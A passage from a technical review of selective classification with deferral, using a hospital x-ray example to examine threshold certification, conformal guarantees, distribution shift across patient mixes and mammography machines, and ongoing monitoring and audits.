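The method chooses the passing threshold with the most coverage, and defers everything if none passes. At the hospital, 0.90 only just passes, since $6+1=0.05\times140$. 0.95 also passes, and 0.80 fails. The method therefore returns 0.90, the same threshold as plug-in selection, but now with a claimed guarantee.

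That guarantee cannot hold under the theorem's only condition, which is that the calibration and test cases are exchangeable. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of cases at every score, and the error limit is 5%. The 20 highest-scoring calibration cases are all correct with probability $0.9^{20}$, or 12%, and a threshold that accepts just those cases then passes because $0+1\le0.05\times20$. So the system finds a passing threshold at least 12% of the time, and any new case it then accepts has a 10% chance of being wrong. The cases in this example are independent, hence exchangeable, so the theorem needs a further condition, perhaps that the scores rank cases well or that the choice of threshold is stable.

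The method did well in experiments where the scores were useful. On a set of common-sense questions, OpenChat-3.5's accepted answers had an average error of 4.97% over 500 random splits, against a limit of 5%. An average so close to the limit suggests that many individual splits exceeded it, which the weaker guarantee allows. On trivia questions with the same limit, the method accepted 71.9% of Qwen2.5-14B's correct answers, compared with 62.4% for a method based on exact binomial bounds. At least part of that difference comes from the weaker guarantee.

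Wang and colleagues also let a small model pass uncertain questions to a larger one. At a 5% error limit, this raised the share of accepted questions from 20.3% to 33.9% for one pair of models. Setting each model's threshold separately did not keep the combined error within the limit, so a site that defers to another program has to set the two thresholds together.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) provides the missing stability condition for a closely related rule. Conformal risk control is a general method for limiting an average loss that never rises as a parameter increases, and it can fail badly for other losses. The paper shows that a weaker guarantee still holds for those losses if removing one case from the data would not change the chosen threshold much.

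For selective classification, the rule is simply to take the lowest threshold whose measured error is within the limit, which is plug-in selection for maximum coverage. If no threshold that accepts cases passes, the rule defers everything. Let $K$ be the largest number of places in the sorted list by which the threshold can move when one case is removed. For a limit below 50%, the paper bounds the average selective error by

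$$\lambda+\frac{2(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb E[K]}{n+1}.$$

The proof's final step appears to omit a division by the coverage. The proof bounds a loss averaged over all cases, and the penalty must be divided by the coverage to give an error rate among accepted cases. With 400 x-rays, a 5% limit and 35% coverage, each place in $\mathbb E[K]$ adds 0.47 percentage points to the penalty before the division and about 1.4 points after it.

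The chosen threshold can be unstable when the dataset is small. In the earlier example, a threshold of 0.86 accepted 180 x-rays with 9 errors, exactly 5%. If one correctly classified x-ray were missing, the error would be 5.03% and the search would have to pick another threshold, possibly many places away. Angelopoulos suggests estimating $\mathbb E[K]$ by resampling the data, and expects it to be small when scores rank cases well. But the estimate is uncertain, so a site that relies on it no longer has an exact guarantee.

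### One certificate for three limits

*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) extends the stronger guarantee to selective error, coverage and utility at once. Utility is the value of the accepted cases minus the cost of the deferrals. The site uses one split of the data for training and a second to fix the menu of candidates and the limits. On the third, the method calculates an upper bound on error and lower bounds on coverage and utility for every candidate. It then picks the candidate with the highest lower bound on utility among those that meet the error limit and the coverage floor. If none meets both, it returns "INFEASIBLE".

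This suits a site that has to defend a coverage floor as well as an error limit, but it needs far more data than the hospital has. For $K$ candidates and a coverage floor $\omega$, the third split must contain at least

$$\frac{32\ln(32K/\delta)}{\omega}$$

cases. For six thresholds, a 30% floor and $\delta=0.05$, that is 881. With 400 cases, the condition would hold only for a floor above 66%.

Even 881 x-rays would not be enough to certify a threshold with 35% coverage. At that sample size, the error bound includes a fixed allowance of about 2.4 percentage points of all cases. The 5% error limit leaves room for only 1.75 points (35% of 5%), even if the classifier makes no errors. The hospital would need about 1,400 labelled x-rays, with about 490 accepted and no errors among them. With Bonferroni, the error limit alone requires 94 accepted cases with no errors.

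Part of the reason is that Yu and Liu allow any bounded loss, whereas the binomial test works only when each prediction is scored as right or wrong. Their ImageNet experiments used 33,000 certification cases. On one image-segmentation dataset, their method certified coverage 22 percentage points higher than the comparison method, but on another it brought no gain. A hospital that counts only wrong diagnoses would do better with exact binomial tests.

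### Splitting or correcting on small data

For right-or-wrong errors, there are two practical options: choose and test the threshold on separate cases, or use the same cases for both and correct for the number of thresholds on the menu. Suppose the hospital started again with 400 new x-rays. If it split them in half and picked 0.90 on the first half, the second half would contain about 70 accepted cases, and the threshold would pass only with no errors. If it used all 400 for both steps with a Bonferroni correction, there would be about 140 accepted cases, and 0.90 could pass with at most 1 error. If it had fixed 0.90 beforehand, it could test on the same 140 without the correction, and 0.90 could pass with up to 2 errors.

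| True error at 0.90 | Chance of passing: split in half | Bonferroni for six | Fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 59% | 83% |
| 2% | 24% | 23% | 47% |
| 4.3% | 5% | 2% | 6% |

Splitting and correcting perform similarly, and neither is reliable at this sample size. With splitting, the first half of the data may also lead the hospital to pick a worse threshold than 0.90, a risk the table leaves out. Correcting lets the hospital test all six thresholds and use whichever passes. A Bonferroni correction requires 94 error-free accepted cases, while splitting the data equally would require 118 accepted cases, 59 in each half.

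A site that already has data for choosing the threshold, as the hospital does, can use every new case for the test. If the hospital labels only the x-rays accepted at 0.90, it would need 2,600 labels instead of about 7,400 for an even chance of certification at a true error of 4.3%. A fixed sequence of tests that starts at 0.90 has the same advantages as a single test and also lets the hospital test 0.80 if 0.90 passes, although it would then need labels for the x-rays accepted at 0.80 too.

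The hospital can also raise the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95, which lowers coverage but reduces the number of labels needed. If the true error at 0.95 is 1.7%, as measured, a test with 181 accepted x-rays would pass about 80% of the time. At 15% coverage, the hospital would have to collect about 1,200 x-rays, compared with nearly 16,000 for the same chance of passing at 0.90. But the 1.7% is based on a single error, and the radiologists would have to read 85% of all x-rays instead of 65%.

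## What happens when the cases at the site change?

The guarantees in the previous section assume that the validation cases and future cases are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them together is equally likely. If the hospital's 400 validation x-rays were exchangeable with next year's, nobody could do better than guess which were which after they were shuffled and their dates removed. X-rays collected in winter may not be exchangeable with those that arrive in summer.

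A test split drawn at random from the same archive as the validation split cannot reveal this problem, because random assignment makes the two exchangeable. Cases collected later or elsewhere are a more demanding test.

### Which changes matter

Coverage depends only on the scores of the incoming cases. Selective error also depends on how often the classifier is wrong on the cases it accepts, so either can change without the other.

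| Change | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|
| Another site | Usually moves | Usually moves |
| Another mix of diseases or patients | Moves if the classifier accepts some groups more often than others | Moves if error rates differ between groups of accepted cases |
| New equipment | Moves if it shifts the scores | Usually moves |
| Updated model with shifted scores | Moves | Usually moves |
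| Reviewers make more or fewer mistakes | Stays the same | Stays the same, but the combined error moves |
| Experts change what counts as a correct diagnosis | Stays the same | Moves |

An updated model can break a limit even if its predictions stay the same. Suppose an update replaces every score with its square root. An x-ray that scored 0.81 now scores 0.90, so the hospital's threshold of 0.90 accepts nearly the same x-rays as 0.80 did before. On the validation split, coverage would rise from 35% to almost 55% and selective error from 4.3% to nearly 5.9%, which is over the limit. Squaring the scores would have the opposite effect, cutting coverage to about 15%.

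Reviewers affect only the deferred cases. If a heavier workload raises the radiologists' error rate on those cases from 10% to 15%, the combined errors rise from 32 to 45, while coverage and selective error do not change.

### When the patient mix changes

Suppose the hospital's 400 validation x-rays came from adults and children, and the threshold stays at 0.90:

| Group | X-rays | Accepted | Errors | Coverage | Selective error |
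|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 300 | 120 | 3 | 40% | 2.5% |
| Children | 100 | 20 | 3 | 20% | 15% |
| All | 400 | 140 | 6 | 35% | 4.3% |

Treat these rates as the true ones, and let $p$ be the share of x-rays that come from children. Then

$$\phi=0.4(1-p)+0.2p,\qquad R=\frac{0.4(1-p)\times0.025+0.2p\times0.15}{\phi}.$$

| Share of children | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% | 3.2% |
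| 25% (validation split) | 35% | 4.3% |
| 33% | 33% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 30% | 6.7% |
| 75% | 25% | 10.0% |

If a children's clinic nearby closes and half the x-rays now come from children, the hospital exceeds its 5% limit, even though the classifier is as accurate on each group as before. A larger validation split would not have helped, because it would only have measured the error for the old mix more precisely. The mix of liver cancer cases at West China Hospital shifted in a similar way, with the rarer type making up a larger share.

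In this example, coverage falls as selective error rises, which would give the hospital a warning. Coverage falls because the classifier accepts a smaller share of children's x-rays than of adults'. Suppose it instead accepted 35% of each group, with 2 errors among 105 accepted adult x-rays and 4 among 35 accepted children's x-rays. The validation totals would be the same, and selective error would again rise to 6.7% when half the x-rays came from children, but coverage would stay at 35%.

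### Thresholds on other machines

Mia, a commercial program that reads mammograms, came with a threshold of 0.1117. It recommends recalling a woman for more tests if her score is at or above that threshold. On 55,916 past screenings in the Grampian region of Scotland, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the screening service had recalled 5.0%. The program still ranked the women well. The chance that a woman with cancer scored higher than one without (the area under the ROC curve, or AUC) was 0.95.

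The developer then used some of the screenings to set a new threshold, but Mia's recall rate jumped at a different date on each of four machines. Each jump coincided with a software upgrade on that machine, which raised the monthly recall rate from 8–13% to 24–39% even though Mia had not changed. The radiologists' recall rate stayed about the same. With a separate threshold for each software version, Mia's recall rate on 45,444 other screenings was 13.0%, compared with 48.3% at the preset threshold.

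If Mia were a deferring classifier that cleared every woman below the threshold, its coverage would be 87% at the new thresholds and 52% at the old, preset one. At the new thresholds, 26 of 39,548 cleared cases would be cancers that the screening service had found, compared with 5 of 23,515 at the old one, so the rate of missed cancers would be about three times as high. The old threshold would be safer for the cleared women but would leave far more work for radiologists.

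A threshold can also flag too few cases, which is more dangerous. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran another commercial program on 22,673 mammograms from six Swiss screening sites. The same threshold, 23 on a scale of 0 to 100, flagged 23.5% of images from Siemens machines, 22.7% from GE machines and only 5.0% from Philips machines. At that threshold, the program missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips machines, compared with 2 of 62 on the Siemens machines. From the flagging rate alone, a manager might have concluded that the Philips sites were saving the most work.

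The best thresholds for the three makes were 16 for Philips, 30 for GE and 37 for Siemens. These reduced the overall flagged share from 18.6% to 12.7%, but the program still missed 8 of the 33 cancers on Philips images. Changing the threshold cannot correct a poor ranking, and Blum and colleagues suggest that a site may have to stop using the program on a machine where the ranking is poor. They had too few cancers to choose the thresholds on one part of the data and test them on another, so the improvement is probably somewhat overstated.

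In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) deliberately set thresholds on one population and applied them to another, using three AI systems and images from three Swedish regions. Thresholds set on GE images and applied to Philips images raised false positives by 63% to 442% across the systems. The reverse reduced false positives by 39% to 78%, but also reduced cancer detection by 13% to 33%. These systems tended to score Philips images higher than GE images, whereas the program in Switzerland scored them lower, so a site can't assume that a make of machine always shifts scores in the same direction.

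The patient mix also affected false positives. When Schurz and colleagues set the threshold on cancers from younger women and healthy images from older women, false positives on the full population rose by 95–160%. Leaving out the small group with the densest breasts raised false positives by 27–35%, although the AUC barely changed.

A threshold may not transfer even when the AUC is similar. *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system for breast cancer* (2023) reports AUCs of 0.93 and 0.92 for one program on two makes of machine. At the same threshold, the program found 90.1% of cancers on one and 81.8% on the other.

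Some thresholds transfer between machines. In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023), which covers 275,900 mammograms, one operating point gave similar specificities (89.2–89.9%) on three makes of machine in a UK region. Across all the regions and machines, specificity ranged from 89.2% to 96.1%, so the false-positive rate ranged from 3.9% to 10.8%. The researchers attribute this variation to regional differences. Whatever the cause, a site that buys the program can find out where it falls in this range only by testing the program on local validation cases.

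### Promising both limits after a shift

Suppose the hospital has labelled x-rays from before the change in patients and only unlabelled ones from after it. In the preprint *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) ask when such a hospital can still guarantee both a selective error of at most $\lambda$ and a coverage of at least $\omega$ on the new cases. They assume covariate shift, which means the mix of cases changes but a given kind of case is as likely to be misclassified as before.

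Let $w(x)$ be the frequency of a kind of case after the change divided by its frequency before. When the children's share doubles from 25% to 50%, $w$ is 2 for children and $2/3$ for adults. The hospital can multiply its old counts by these weights. The 6 errors become $3\times2+3\times\tfrac23=8$, and the 140 accepted x-rays become $20\times2+120\times\tfrac23=120$. The ratio of errors to accepted x-rays is 6.7%, the same as in the table above.

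Selective error on the new cases is within the limit exactly when

$$\mathbb E\bigl[w(X)\,\mathbf 1[s(X)\ge t]\,(\mathbf 1[h(X)\ne Y]-\lambda)\bigr]\le 0,$$

where the average is over the old cases. With a 5% limit, each accepted error adds 0.95 and each accepted correct answer subtracts 0.05. The hospital's total is $-1$ for the old mix and $+2$ for the new one, so the threshold no longer passes.

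The site checks the error limit on the labelled old cases because only they come with diagnoses. It checks the coverage floor on the unlabelled new cases, since this only requires counting how many of them the classifier accepts.

To say how many cases each limit needs, Liu and colleagues use the highest coverage at which any rule could meet the error limit on the new cases. The slack $s$ is the distance from the floor up to this highest coverage. Let $\kappa$ be the amount by which the error probability of the last cases below it exceeds $\lambda$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the site needs

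$$n\approx\frac{\omega}{(\kappa s)^2}\ \text{labelled old cases},\qquad m\approx\frac{\omega}{s^2}\ \text{unlabelled new cases}.$$

In the first section's example, four equally common kinds of case had error probabilities of 1%, 3%, 8% and 30%. With a 3% limit, the highest coverage was 60%, and the last cases accepted were of the 8% kind, so $\kappa=0.05$. A coverage floor of 50% leaves a slack of 0.10, and the formulas then give 20,000 labelled cases and 50 unlabelled ones. The labelled count is large because stopping at 50% coverage leaves room for only half an error per 100 cases, and detecting such a small margin takes many labels. Halving the slack would quadruple both counts.

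The constants are large in practice, so these figures are useful mainly for comparison with each other. The proof that no method can work with fewer cases applies only to error limits between 20% and 90%, so it doesn't cover the hospital's 5% limit.

### When the shift is unknown

A site rarely knows $w$ and might know only a bound, such as that no kind of case has become more than twice as common. Liu and colleagues prove that such a bound is not enough for a procedure that works in general, however many cases the site collects. Their proof uses an error limit of 50% and a floor of 50%. For any sample size, they construct a situation in which coverage could reach 75% within the error limit, yet any procedure whose guarantee holds in all situations must refuse at least half the time.

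In an extreme hypothetical case, x-rays come in so many subtly different kinds that no kind in the labelled old sample appears again in the new one. The classifier is always right on half the kinds and always wrong on the rest, and nothing about an unfamiliar kind shows which half it belongs to. After the change, either the easy kinds have become twice as common and the hard ones have vanished, so selective error is 0%, or the reverse has happened and it is 100%. The old labels and the new x-rays look the same in both situations, because the hospital has no label for any kind it now sees. Larger samples don't help if the number of kinds can be larger still.

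The hospital could guard against the worst shift the bound allows. If any kind of x-ray can become twice as common, the 6 errors could count as 12, while the number of accepted x-rays could fall to 120, the lowest that meets the floor. Selective error could then be 10%, so no threshold with similar errors would pass.

Liu and colleagues make the problem solvable by dividing the cases into a fixed number of groups before looking at the data, and assuming that only the sizes of the groups change. Their procedure is:

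1. Split the old cases in two, and the new cases in two.
2. Use one part of each to estimate $w$ for every group, by dividing its share of the new cases by its share of the old ones.
3. On the remaining old cases, calculate an upper bound on the weighted total for each threshold. Require it to be below zero by a margin that covers errors in the estimated weights.
4. On the remaining new cases, calculate a lower bound on coverage and compare it with the floor.
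5. Return the passing threshold with the highest lower bound on coverage, or refuse if none passes.

Each threshold must fall on a boundary between groups, so the hospital would have to divide its patients by score as well as age. Six thresholds and two age groups already make 12 groups.

The guarantee fails if the mix of cases within a group changes. If the validation children were mostly teenagers and the new ones are mostly toddlers, a weight of 2 for all children could be badly wrong. In simulations that deliberately changed the mix within groups, the procedure certified thresholds that violated the limits, and its output gave no sign of the problem.

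### How often the procedure certifies anything

Liu and colleagues tested several methods on 1,024 synthetic settings, with at least 1,000 runs each and an allowed failure probability of 5%. The last column counts settings where a method broke a limit significantly more often than allowed, after a correction for testing many settings.

| Method | Settings where it issued a threshold | Settings with too many violations |
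|---|---|---|
| Certificate with known weights | 583 | 0 |
| Certificate with estimated weights | 8 | 0 |
| Error limit only, no coverage floor | 112 | 108 |
| Plug-in selection | 1,024 | 662 |
| Guard against the worst shift | 0 | 0 |

No threshold issued under either certificate broke a limit in any run. Plug-in selection always returned a threshold, and it broke a limit in about 18% of runs. This is strong evidence against using plug-in selection after a shift, but weaker evidence for the certificate with estimated weights, which is the one a real site could use. That certificate issued a threshold in fewer than 1% of the settings, and the simulated shifts were of the kind it assumes.

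The method refuses to certify a threshold mostly because it needs so much data. In one setting, the version with known weights always certified a threshold at a sample size of 16,384, while the version with estimated weights needed about a million. With 16 groups instead of 4, even a million was too few. Liu and colleagues have not shown that every method needs this much data, so a better way of estimating the weights might need less.

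Another test used real data, with labelled questions about Wikipedia articles (the SQuAD dataset) as the old cases and questions about news articles (NewsQA) as the new ones. The limits were at most 10% error and at least 60% coverage. The procedure refused in all 2,000 resamples, 1,000 for each of two language models.

The procedure was probably right to return no threshold. By a later estimate from the news labels, Llama-3-8B could meet the error limit only up to 5% coverage, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash only up to 21%. Plug-in selection returned a threshold for Llama in 99.9% of resamples, with an average selective error of 27.8%. It returned one for DeepSeek in a single resample, and that threshold also broke the error limit. But the procedure needs so much data that it might have returned no threshold even if 60% coverage had been achievable within the error limit, so this test can't show whether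 it would find a good threshold when one exists.

### What a site can monitor

The hospital can track its acceptance rate without any labels. If 700 x-rays arrive each week and true coverage is 35%, the weekly rate has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. A fall to 30%, as would happen if half the patients were children, would usually stand out within a week or two. An alarm set at two standard errors would also go off by chance about one week in twenty, or two or three times a year.

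The site should track each machine and patient group separately. In Grampian, the machines received the software upgrade at different times, and a single recall rate for the whole service would have made the jumps harder to see. Opposite changes in two groups can also cancel out in the total.

Selective error is harder to monitor because by default people review only the deferred cases. The classifier's mistakes on accepted cases go unnoticed until a patient returns with a missed fracture. The hospital therefore needs radiologists to read a random sample of accepted x-rays without seeing the classifier's answers. Reading only the x-rays that led to complaints would give a biased error rate.

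Such an audit is slow to detect moderate changes. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in selective error from 4.3% to 6.7%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, requires about 520 audited x-rays, which takes about five months at 25 a week. A jump to 15% would usually show up in two or three weeks. Changes in coverage and in the mix of patients are therefore useful early warnings, but selective error can change even when coverage doesn't.

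A program that flags unusual cases could give another warning. Zhu (2026), in *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis*, points out that the scores from such programs measure how unusual a case is, not how likely the classifier is to fail on it. For example, the classifier may correctly read an x-ray of a rare implant but miss a fracture in an x-ray that looks familiar.

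The audit's accuracy also depends on its labels. When Schurz and colleagues counted cancers diagnosed within one year of a mammogram, radiologists appeared to have found 93% of them. With three years of follow-up, the figure was 54%. An audit with only a few weeks of follow-up may miss many errors.

### Choosing the threshold again

A hospital that finds a shift might label 400 new x-rays every month and choose the threshold again from each batch. This keeps the data recent, but it repeats the selection problem twelve times a year. With 140 accepted x-rays in each batch, a threshold with a true error of 7% has a 96% chance of meeting the 5% limit in at least one batch during the year.

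The threshold would also move when nothing had changed. If the true error rate at 0.90 stayed at 4.3%, the hospital would still count more than 7 errors in 140 about one month in four and drop the threshold.

The risk of certifying a bad threshold grows as the hospital repeats the test. If each monthly test has a 5% chance of certifying a bad threshold, the chance of at least one such mistake in a year can reach 46% with independent batches. To keep the yearly chance at 5%, the hospital could limit the chance for each test to one-twelfth of that, or about 0.42%. Each test would then need at least 107 error-free accepted cases instead of 59.

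It is better to keep the threshold fixed until a trigger set in advance occurs, such as an audit result or an equipment upgrade. The hospital can then switch to its approved fallback, collect new cases after the change, choose a threshold on some of them and test it on the rest.

The kind of change determines which old data the hospital can still use. After a model update, it can reuse its old validation x-rays if the developer did not train the update on them. Their diagnoses are still correct, so the hospital only has to run the new version on them. If the hospital changes its x-ray machine, it needs new images, because the old ones don't show what the new machine would have produced.
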